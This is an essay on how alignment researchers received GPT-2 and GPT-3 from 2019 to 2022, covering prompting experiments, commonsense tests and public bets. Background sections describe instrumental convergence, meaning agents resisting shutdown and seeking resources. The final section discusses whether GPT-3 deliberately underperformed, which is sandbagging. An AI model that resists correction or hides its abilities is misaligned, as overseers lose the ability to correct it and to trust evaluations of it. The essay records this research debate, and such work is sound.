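# How AI alignment researchers received the first large language models, 2019 to 2022

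## The models, the people who reacted and what they had expected

AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. For most of the field's history, its researchers wrote about machines that nobody had built. In February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size. OpenAI had trained both only to guess the next word of a text, yet they could also translate, summarise and answer questions, GPT-3 much better than GPT-2. Alignment researchers disagreed about how much this mattered, and many were unsure whether their theory applied to such programs at all. They argued mostly on two public web forums in the years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and far more people joined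 in.

### How a text predictor comes to do other things

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens to choose from. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single guesses:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given".

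A training program runs the model over real text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The program tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over the text. A token that the model gave a one in two chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave a one in a hundred chance has a loss of 4.6. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it and the training set can be as large as the web. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

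*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, argued that learning to predict text should also teach a program to translate. One can write almost any language task as a single string, such as an instruction to translate, followed by an English sentence and its French counterpart. A conventional translation system trains on predicting only the French, while a language model trains on predicting the entire string. A model that predicted the string as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. The paper acknowledged that training might not get near that point. In preliminary experiments, large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than under direct supervision.

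The web already contains such strings, so nobody has to compose them. Radford and colleagues found many sentences in their training data that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English, such as "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by "Patented without government warranty". A model that knows some French assigns less probability to the wrong English words there. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform tasks demonstrated in text because doing so improves its predictions. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, attributes the result to the variety of the training text. The team had gathered eight million web pages by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up.

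The best-known illustration is "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people on the internet write before a brief summary of a long post. The GPT-2 team added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article and let the model continue. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to summarise, but a summary was the most likely continuation of that text, and the model produced something like one. Its summaries were poor. Measured by the words and phrases they shared with reference summaries, they barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and they often confused details such as how many cars had been in a crash. But the score fell by 6.4 points when the team left out the cue, so the cue was changing what the model did.

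There were hints of this before GPT-2. *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) presented OpenAI's first GPT, which needed fine-tuning for serious use, meaning further training on labelled examples of each task. But it also described a way to classify the sentiment of film reviews without extra training. OpenAI added the word "very" to a sentence from a review and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This gave the correct answer about 80 per cent of the time.

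| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training text | Training compute, in petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | a few thousand books, about 5 GB | about 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 GB | tens |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | about 3,640 |

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) counts six operations per parameter for every token of GPT-3's training text, with one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction and four more operations to work out the corrections. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The first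 GPT was trained on eight graphics processors for a month. For GPT-2, the paper gives only the rough figure in the table. The method changed little between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The GPT-3 team described their approach as a relatively straightforward scaling up of the model, the data and the length of training, and earlier experiments on how loss falls with size had given them reason to expect it to work.

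They chose to study few-shot learning in the larger model. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, adds an unfinished one, and leaves the model to continue. One prompt defined an invented animal, the "whatpu", and gave a sentence about travellers in Africa who saw some. It then defined a second invented word, "To do a 'farduddle' means to jump up and down really fast," and ended where an example sentence should begin. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

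Brown and colleagues distinguished three settings by the number of examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The model's parameters do not change in any of these settings. Any adaptation happens while the model reads the prompt and does not carry over to the next one. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, but left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had already seen in training. Much of the later dispute over GPT-3 was about that question. The GPT-2 team had already used the same technique for translation, prompting their model with pairs of English and French sentences separated by an equals sign, but the results were weak.

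### Who the alignment researchers were

In 2019 the alignment community was small enough for one doctoral student to try to summarise its output every week. Rohin Shah, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in the Alignment Newsletter. Its entries separated the summary of each paper or post from a paragraph of opinion, which makes the newsletter an unusually good record of what an informed reader thought at the time. Shah also surveyed the field, organisation by organisation, in a two-part Future of Life Institute podcast. The main groups were his own centre, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the safety researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory.

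MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. The laboratory teams ran experiments on real systems. People from all these places, and many with no institutional affiliation, talked on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site where only approved members could post directly.

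Some of the people who worried about AI were also building it. Dario Amodei was a lead author of a well-known 2016 paper on AI accidents and an author of the GPT-2 paper, and he designed and led the GPT-3 research. Paul Christiano, another author of the accidents paper, went to OpenAI to work on alignment after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and, according to Filan (2021), came to run its language model alignment team. The GPT-3 paper thanks Christiano for early discussions of language model scaling. GPT-3 can hardly have surprised such people, and their silence or calm on the forums in 2020 is weak evidence of what they thought.

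The record consists largely of posts and comments by people who chose to write them, so it is not a representative sample of researchers' views. Laboratory staff could not talk freely about unreleased models. MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, so its views on GPT-3 reached the public mainly through remarks by individuals. Vote counts do not correct for these gaps. A high score on LessWrong means that readers found a post worth reading, which they often do with posts they think are wrong, and the site gives more weight to the votes of established users. Even a highly upvoted opinion is therefore usually too little evidence to say what "the community thought". But posts and comments are dated, so a prediction from mid-2020 about whether a larger model would manage some task can still be checked.

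### What they had been preparing for

Shah noted in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (January 2020), which drew on some 500 articles, that much of the foundational writing about AI risk concerned agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by choosing actions. The traditional argument was roughly that a powerful AI would avoid inconsistent choices that others could exploit to drain its resources. Certain theorems show that an agent with suitably consistent choices behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, its utility function. Maximising one quantity, the argument went, is likely to push the rest of the world into extreme states, where ordinary engineering precautions fail.

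In 2012 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could be a superb engineer whose only aim is to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, people cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's goal unaltered are useful for nearly any goal, so an agent could resist its owners without being hostile to them. By the time of Shah's review, the claim had some mathematical support. In a simple formal model of decision-making, agents with randomly drawn utility functions tended to seek control over their own future.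 Shah called this result suggestive.

The complexity of value is the idea that what people care about has too many parts for a short formula to capture. An optimiser whose goal omits a few of those parts may sacrifice them. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom's goal covers only the water in the cauldron, flooding the workshop carries no penalty.

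These claims describe what follows once a machine has a goal. They do not settle whether a particular way of building machines will produce one that has a goal, and people did not know this about programs like GPT-2. Some researchers had raised the question before GPT-2 appeared. Shah's review explains that the theorems do not imply that a real system will be goal-directed, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function if one chooses the function afterwards. The case for expecting agents rested on intuitions and conceptual arguments, which Shah still thought quite strong. Eric Drexler, of the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of specialised services with no single agent in charge.

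Researchers also assumed that AI systems would be agents when they considered how a machine would learn human values. They mostly imagined that a system would watch people act and infer what they wanted. But behaviour reflects both what people want and how badly they pursue it, and the two can't be separated by observing behaviour alone. A system that copied people would avoid this problem, but it would also copy their mistakes, and researchers wanted a system that did better than people. In the comments under the review, one reader was surprised that alignment researchers had paid so little attention to supervised learning, which trains a system on examples labelled with the right answers and was by far the most common way of teaching existing systems. One reply objected that labelling everything we care about would usually cost too much, and another comment suggested that better use of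 unlabelled data might reduce the cost. None of these comments mentioned GPT-2, which had learned from unlabelled data.

The achievements that caught people's attention also pointed towards agents. Under "AI Progress", the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists six results in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains a system by rewarding it for success. They include programs that beat strong players at StarCraft, Dota and poker, and a robot hand that could sometimes solve a Rubik's cube. The review covers GPT-2 and two other language models in one sentence, describing them all as "eerily good at capturing language". Shah introduced the list as merely some results he found interesting, so it is limited evidence of what he thought mattered. When GPT-2 came out, he had called its results "pretty impressive" in the Alignment Newsletter and admitted surprise that roughly ten times more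 data and a model ten times larger had been enough to produce them.

A more practical strand of work had started from existing machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It listed five research problems that people could start on immediately, such as how to stop a system from causing damage on the way to its goal. Its typical examples were still robots or game-playing programs acting for reward.

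Christiano made the most deliberate case for starting from known methods. In November 2016 he urged alignment researchers to concentrate on what he called prosaic AI, a system that matches human abilities using techniques like the existing ones and far more computing power, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent and gave several reasons for working on it first. Researchers could start immediately, because the problem would look much the same when prosaic AI arrived. Powerful AI was also more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years than if it came later. Finally, he thought alignment techniques for prosaic AI would probably also matter for whatever people ended up building.

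Some researchers, particularly at MIRI, thought the project was hopeless. They believed that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that a world that reached human-level AI without that understanding would already be in deep trouble. Christiano replied that nobody had come close to showing that the problem was unsolvable. He added that if it was, people badly needed to know, because the only remaining protection would be an agreement not to build such systems.

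GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit Christiano's description of prosaic AI, since they combined known methods with more computing power, but they matched his forecast of its training less closely. He thought a superhuman prosaic system would most likely be built with reinforcement learning, because other methods seemed to need new ideas to exceed the human level. His example of the danger was an automated company that maximises its profits until neither its shareholders nor the law can control it. In his view, engineers knew how to reward a system for an easily measured quantity like profit but had no way to reward it for carrying out human wishes. GPT-2, which was trained on eight million web pages without any reward, was a different case from the one he had analysed.

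## Reading samples and asking test questions

Most alignment researchers first encountered GPT-2 through a handful of sample texts on a web page. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model, so anyone who wanted to judge the full one had to rely on the samples the company had published. The best known was a news story about unicorns. Someone at OpenAI wrote the opening, in which scientists find a herd in a remote valley in the Andes and learn that the animals speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the rest, including remarks from a researcher called Pérez. The result reads like a university press release, but it contradicts itself by naming the species Ovid's Unicorn "after their distinctive horn" and then giving the animals four horns in the next sentence.

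OpenAI disclosed that it had picked its samples. It labelled the unicorn story "10 tries" and acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote to the announcement, though the team thought the samples were not too unrepresentative. OpenAI said that about half of the model's texts were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Readers therefore knew that the published samples were better than GPT-2's usual output, but they disagreed about what those samples showed.

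### Skimming and dreaming

Sarah Constantin, a writer with graduate training in mathematics, found the samples disturbingly good until she read them slowly. In Constantin (2019), *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, she listed the errors she had missed on a quick reading. In a *Lord of the Rings* battle scene, the morning mist clears and day turns to dusk. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, doctors rebuild his brain from a sample taken near his chest, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when she asked them to look.

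Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass "the Turing test against humans on autopilot". In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, so her claim is mostly about how closely the judge is paying attention. She noticed the absurdities in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but none in one about video games, which did not. She borrowed the term "babbling" from the economist Robin Hanson, who uses it for stringing together words that usually go together, as his students did in essays on ideas they had not understood. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most of them failed a simple maths problem. These examples suggest that fluent language is weak evidence of reasoning, whether it comes from a person or a program.

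Constantin's evidence was introspection and a few anecdotes, and several of her readers said they could judge intelligence from conversation perfectly well. A LessWrong commenter gave a more charitable explanation of why skimmers miss errors. People overlook a repeated "the" because they correct it without noticing, and they may repair a contradictory story in the same way, so skimmers may have supplied some of the coherence they saw in the unicorn story. Constantin also held that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not deliberate reasoning. The samples were consistent with this view, which she had formed in 2017, but they did not test it.

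Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog had a large following in the alignment community, saw the same slips and drew a broader conclusion. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he observed that the battle scene had the right characters, the right setting and a rousing speech at the end, but muddled details. The dwarf Gimli is in the thick of the fighting yet has not taken part in it, and it is unclear whether there is one magic ring or two. Alexander compared this to the logic of dreams, drawing on a theory in neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong. During sleep the predictions continue with nothing to correct them, much as GPT-2 continues from a prompt without checking anything against the world.

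Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand the neuroscience. He also offered a more mundane explanation, that bad prediction machines might just sound like this, whether they are small language models or brains running at low power. Either way, he thought GPT-2 was doing a poor version of what people do.

A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander to object that GPT-2 only blended up the internet and served the slurry. Alexander replied, in a piece read aloud on SSC Podcast (2019), that people do the same. His example was a student plagiarizing a sentence about mitochondria. A careless plagiarist copies it word for word, a more careful one changes some words, and a better one restructures the sentence. The most careful keeps only the idea, which nobody calls plagiarism. *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (Alexander, 2019) offers only modest evidence from the model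 itself. GPT-2 could sometimes count from one to five or match a phrase to its acronym, though nobody had taught it either skill. Alexander inferred that reason might arise in the same way. He imagined prompting a predictor that had almost unlimited data and computing power with "P != NP", a famous unproved conjecture in computer science. To predict the next step of any proof well, it would need a model of mathematics, and it could then write the proof one likely step at a time.

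The thought experiment challenges anyone who thinks that "pattern-matching" and "understanding" are different kinds of process, because they have to say where one stops and the other begins. But it relies heavily on unlimited resources, and GPT-2's samples gave little idea how close any affordable model would come to that limiting case. Alexander said that he meant to play down humans more than to play up GPT-2. In a later forum discussion, *Does GPT-2 understand anything?*, one participant complained, as many sceptics did, that GPT-2 could not reason with whatever understanding it had. The example was a passage that gave the same reason for supporting recycling and for opposing it, namely that recycling does not help the environment.

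### Marcus's questions and an argument from his own book

By January 2020 anyone could type a prompt into a website that ran GPT-2. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies, did so and published the results in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient. He treated the model as a test of an old philosophical dispute. Nativists such as Kant and the linguist Noam Chomsky think that minds start out with much structure, such as a universal grammar or a grasp of objects and causes. Empiricists, following John Locke, think that experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 starts with no notion of nouns, verbs, space or time, and has only a general learning procedure and a great deal of text. If that were enough for understanding, Locke would have been close to right.

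Marcus granted that the model wrote fluent sentences, kept to a topic fairly well, and coped with typing errors. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and did as well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Of five smaller or less obvious places, it got only the Spanish town of Figueres right. It gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It also got simple sums wrong, answering that two trophies plus another made five and that four plates with a cookie on each held 24 cookies. Its answers changed between runs. When given the same prompt three times, it answered that a man from Delphi most likely spoke Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic.

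OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus called this fundamentally misguided. He argued that people constantly understand words they did not predict, as Shakespeare's audience did when he compared his beloved to a summer's day. He thought comprehension meant working out what has happened, such as how many trophies there are or where the keys are, and that predicting that some number comes next was not enough. The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting well, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would require understanding.

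Marcus concluded more broadly that GPT-2 had been a "monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. His argument from one model's mistakes to the failure of the method assumed that the method had been tested fairly. He asserted that it had, with "every advantage in the world". Four months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was far larger.

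The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who worked in machine learning, had meanwhile answered an earlier round of Marcus's criticism by appealing to Marcus's own work. As a teenager, nostalgebraist had admired Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, which examined 21 neural network models of the English past tense. Children who get a verb wrong usually apply the regular rule and say "eated". The networks tended to produce blends such as "ated", which no rule explains. Marcus argued in the book that simple networks needed more built-in structure. He also argued that a network could manipulate symbols without containing anything that looked like a symbol, so it should be judged by what it did.

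By September 2019 Marcus was objecting that deep learning had no direct way to handle compositionality, the building of complex expressions out of simpler parts. But GPT-2 wrote long, well-formed sentences, with nested clauses and correctly inflected irregular verbs. Nostalgebraist argued that either its architecture handled compositionality indirectly, which Marcus's 2001 book said was good enough, or a machine could write very well without compositionality, which would be a striking discovery about language. Linguists had something to learn in both cases, and nostalgebraist was exasperated that they seemed not to want to learn it. The argument did not require GPT-2 to understand anything, and nostalgebraist agreed with Marcus that it had no common sense and did not know that words refer to things.

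A commenter replied that compositionality concerns meaning, and that GPT-2, which could not reliably give the number of legs on a dog, did not deal with meaning at all. nostalgebraist answered that, in that sense, the point was trivially true of any program that processes only words, and false of networks that write captions for pictures. About a year later, nostalgebraist retracted part of the essay, but not the demand that linguists explain GPT-2's grammar. Marcus had wanted engineers to build known facts about language into their networks, and GPT-2's design included none, so the two positions were never as close as the essay had suggested.

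### 157 tests of GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar examination of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. They gave the model the beginnings of everyday stories and graded its continuations. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. Davis and Marcus later gave the full results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They had run 157 tests with about 80 distinct prompts, trying almost every prompt at two settings, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

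Those totals cannot serve as an error rate, and Davis and Marcus themselves called them "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out the prompts it handled sensibly and kept no record of them. As nostalgebraist pointed out, they could have discarded a hundred successes for every failure they listed.

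The grading bothered nostalgebraist more. One prompt describes a diner with no spoon who tries to drink cold soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and the examiners marked this as a failure because nobody does that in restaurants. In a different run of the juice story, a brother catches the drinker with a look on his face, and the examiners objected that he had no reason to look concerned. But the story is fiction, and a continuation can hardly be wrong about a brother the prompt never mentioned. A strange continuation is also reasonable when the opening is strange. This criticism of the grading applies to many similar cases, but much less to the sawn door, since cutting a door in half does not widen a doorway in any story. The dead juice-drinker is an intermediate case, because Marcus himself thought the wording made grape juice sound like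 a poison, and a human novelist might have taken the same hint.

### The reruns and the bet

In June 2022 Alexander typed Marcus's old prompts into the newest version of GPT-3. By his count in *My Bet*, published on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, it handled between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He gave it four and a half points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In the new completions, the person who drank the juice survived, and the table's legs were removed instead of the door. Alexander disputed some of the remaining failures. He argued that "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent Spanish" is a reasonable guess about how people write, because an American who mentions being fluent in a language probably does not mean English. He concluded that Marcus's examples could not show that GPT-3 lacked true intelligence, because each batch of them stopped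 working within a year or two, but he did not claim that GPT-3 was truly intelligent.

Davis and Marcus responded within days by running 80 of their prompts on the same kind of model. It succeeded on 50 per cent of them, up from 45 per cent in 2020. Outright failures fell from 45 to 40 per cent, and flawed answers stayed at 10 per cent.

Davis and Marcus said that Alexander had tested only past failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They had found some deterioration. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly worked out that six frogs, less two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Their criticism is fair, and it is stronger because the models' output is partly random. When prompts that failed once are run again, some will succeed even if the model hasn't changed. Davis and Marcus's comparison has the same problem in a milder form, because they had also screened their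 prompts for failure in 2020. With 80 tests, a rise of five points is also too small to distinguish from luck.

Davis and Marcus also graded strictly. An answer that suggested asking the waiter for a fork or a straw to eat soup failed because of the fork. Yet they reported that the 2022 model was much less apt to give "risibly bizarre answers" and that its errors had become subtler, an improvement that a three-way grade could easily miss. Any improvement could not be attributed to size alone, as Alexander did in the full title of his post ("AI Size Solves Flubs"), because OpenAI had also fine-tuned the version that Davis and Marcus named, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions.

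Alexander's post also announced a bet about image generators. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, mixed up the relations between objects in a prompt. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader called Vitor thought the fix would require a real model of the world, and saw the same weakness in language models. They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best available generator got every detail right in at least one of the ten images for three of the five prompts.

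Judging pictures was no easier than judging stories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander declared victory after three months, having scored images from Google's Imagen as three out of five. His readers protested, and professional graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI gave him only one. In January 2024 the graders gave DALL-E 3 two. One difficulty, Chen explained in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, was that most of the red basketballs looked orange. On the final day ChatGPT's image generator, 4o, produced all five scenes at the first attempt. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled for Alexander. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

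Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so the training data could have included them or pictures made to match them. He asked the same generator for five figures in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times running. Alexander replied that the generator also succeeded on fresh prompts about as hard as those in the bet, which answers the worry about training data reasonably well. He had already reported that it failed on a long prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, so the two men agree on most of the facts. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

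The questions that Marcus put to GPT-2 have held up less well. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, he asked which of his claims had turned out wrong. He gave his main claim, from 2022, as being that simply scaling up training data would not fix false statements and bad reasoning. A reader replied that current models handled all the reasoning examples in his 2020 essay perfectly well. The old questions cannot be used to settle the claim about scaling, because developers have changed much more than the amount of data since GPT-2.

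### A poem by Emily Dickinson

One of GPT-3's admirers had already run into the problem with training data that worried Marcus. The LessWrong writer orthonormal, who wrote a well-known post about the GPT models, singled out a poem in GPT-3's output for praise. The poem was by Emily Dickinson, and GPT-3 had memorised it in training.

A reader who did not already know the poem could not have told from the text that it was copied. Picking the best of many samples makes this kind of error more likely, because a poem copied from a great poet is likely to be among the best. *Evaluating linguistic novelty in text generation using RAVEN* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) measured how common copying was by comparing the output of GPT-2 and three other language models with their training data. The models were substantially less original than human writers in small-scale structure, such as the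 link between one word and another that depends on it, but at least as original in the structure of whole sentences. They also sometimes copied at length, in a few cases for more than a thousand words. The unicorn story was therefore probably not copied, but a reader who wanted to be sure had to search the training data.

Once copying is ruled out, a success is fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, at least some of the time. Failures are harder to interpret, and nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) gave the clearest account of why in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A mouse in a maze with food at the end has a reason to show what it can do, but a language model is rewarded in training only for predicting how a text continues. The people who wrote its training text were often ignorant, careless or joking, so accurate prediction includes making the mistakes a particular writer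 would make. When a model wrongly answers 24 to the question about cookies, it may be unable to count them, or the prompt may resemble the start of a text in which somebody talks nonsense. Some failures disappeared when the tester reworded the question.

By this reasoning, test questions underestimate every model, but they underestimate larger ones less. Larger models are better at inferring what the tester wants, and nost warned that people mistake this for growth in the ability being tested. This may explain some of the progress that Alexander found in 2022.

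Marcus, however, was often asking whether the models were reliable. He and Davis had written of GPT-3 that "you can never really trust what it says", and by that standard a failure counts whatever its cause. GPT-2 had the man from Delphi speaking Greek in one run out of three. This suggests that it had picked up some connection between Delphi and Greek, but anyone who needed to know which language he spoke could not have relied on it.

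## Prompts that changed what the model seemed able to do

In the summer of 2020, the text that people put before a question to GPT-3 could matter more than the question. *GPT 3*, by Gwern Branwen, who experimented with the model through a trial version of OpenAI's service, described writing prompts as a replacement for ordinary programming. In *GPT-3* (2020), the blogger Arram Sabeti had already made nostalgebraist's point that a failed test proves only that the prompt did not work. Researchers who worry about what an AI system could do would like to know its abilities in advance, and GPT-3 was an early example of a system whose abilities they did not know.

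### How many eyes does the sun have?

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, asked GPT-3 how many eyes various things have. It answered two for a giraffe, eight for a spider, and one each for the sun and a blade of grass. It also answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker concluded that the model had some trouble saying that a question was nonsense. But he had used OpenAI's standard prompt for this kind of session, which consists of five sensible questions with straightforward answers, and text that begins this way rarely goes on to object to a question. Lacker warned that other prompts could change the results drastically.

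Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a different opening, which described a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. It included two nonsense questions as examples. Given this opening, GPT-3 began rejecting absurd questions. Cammarata explained that the model was continuing the text as the AI in it would, not trying to be right. He also told Sabeti that he had tried few prompts and might have been lucky.

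In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti reported the probabilities behind GPT-3's answers, which OpenAI's interface could display. For the question about bonks, "yo" had a probability of 36 per cent, and "A", the start of an ordinary answer, had 17.5 per cent. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, GPT-3 completed the sentence by saying that a quoit has two bonks. GPT-3 could have given either reply all along, and the prompt had changed how likely each one was.

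When the prompt included a longer list of examples, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it accepted was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people on the internet probably get wrong too. It could not have answered five of the seven sensible questions it rejected, such as what Larry Page's email password is. It also gave wrong answers to some questions it accepted, such as that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox.

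These totals somewhat overstate how well the prompt worked. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones. GPT-3 then accepted the question, and he counted it as a success. He then rewrote some of his nonsense examples as eight similar but sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows and where people learn to play the piano, and Sabeti left them out of the totals. The examples had apparently taught the model to react to the words "rainbow" and "Hawaii" as well as to nonsense.

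The argument started again in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a new batch of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they were serious. A LessWrong user called rictic replied, in *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, with another "yo be real" prompt. Ernest Davis (2022), who had tested GPT-3 with Marcus, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense. He added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer and reported every question he tried. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that it did better than chance on a very small sample but was certainly not reliable.

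Cammarata had shown that GPT-3 could call a question nonsense, which refuted Lacker's conclusion as Lacker had worded it. But nobody had shown that it could do so reliably, and Sabeti's trouble with Hawaii fits Davis's suspicion well. A commenter under rictic's post thought the model didn't admit ignorance because of its training text, and would play a truthful character only if the prompt asked for one. Another commenter doubted this, because people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time and because later chatbots trained on human ratings still made things up.

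### John and the parentheses

In July 2020 Arthur Breitman tried to teach balanced parentheses to John, a character in the text adventure AI Dungeon. A sequence is balanced if each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one, with none left over, so "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. John, whose answers GPT-3 wrote, did not learn the rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested on Twitter that GPT-3's failure to recognise balanced parentheses might be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task at all, or able to do it only with a different prompt. But it may instead have picked up the pattern and written John as a character who hadn't. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone reading John's earlier remarks might well predict that John would fail. He found it scariest that nobody could tell which of these had happened.

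He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could prove whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" held back in that run. He did not expect OpenAI to claim the money. Showing that GPT-3 failed under many other prompts would not be enough to win it, since that would settle the matter in a less interesting way. He also urged the company to log every input and random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, because nobody could recreate John's lesson exactly without them.

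Many forum commenters found the offer strange. They said a text predictor would naturally write a slow pupil if the story seemed to contain one, and a clever pupil if the prompt suggested that instead. One commenter compared this to asking for a cartoon and getting one from a system that could also have made a photograph. Breitman attributed much of the result to the role-play, because anyone who role-plays with GPT-3 will meet characters, such as friends and nephews, who don't know things. Several people objected to the word "deliberately". For a text predictor, pretending would mean producing *less* likely text to serve some further goal, and nothing in the transcript pointed to such a goal.

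That objection is right about the word, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's question. GPT-3 might have worked out the correct answer and then used it to write a plausible mistake, or it might never have worked it out. A defender of the bounty wanted to know whether researchers now had a real example of something they had only predicted, an AI leaving an ability unused because the character it was playing would lack it, and whether anyone had tools to detect this. A sceptic of the whole exercise was 99 per cent sure there was no way to tell from the model's weights, so the two sides agreed on that point.

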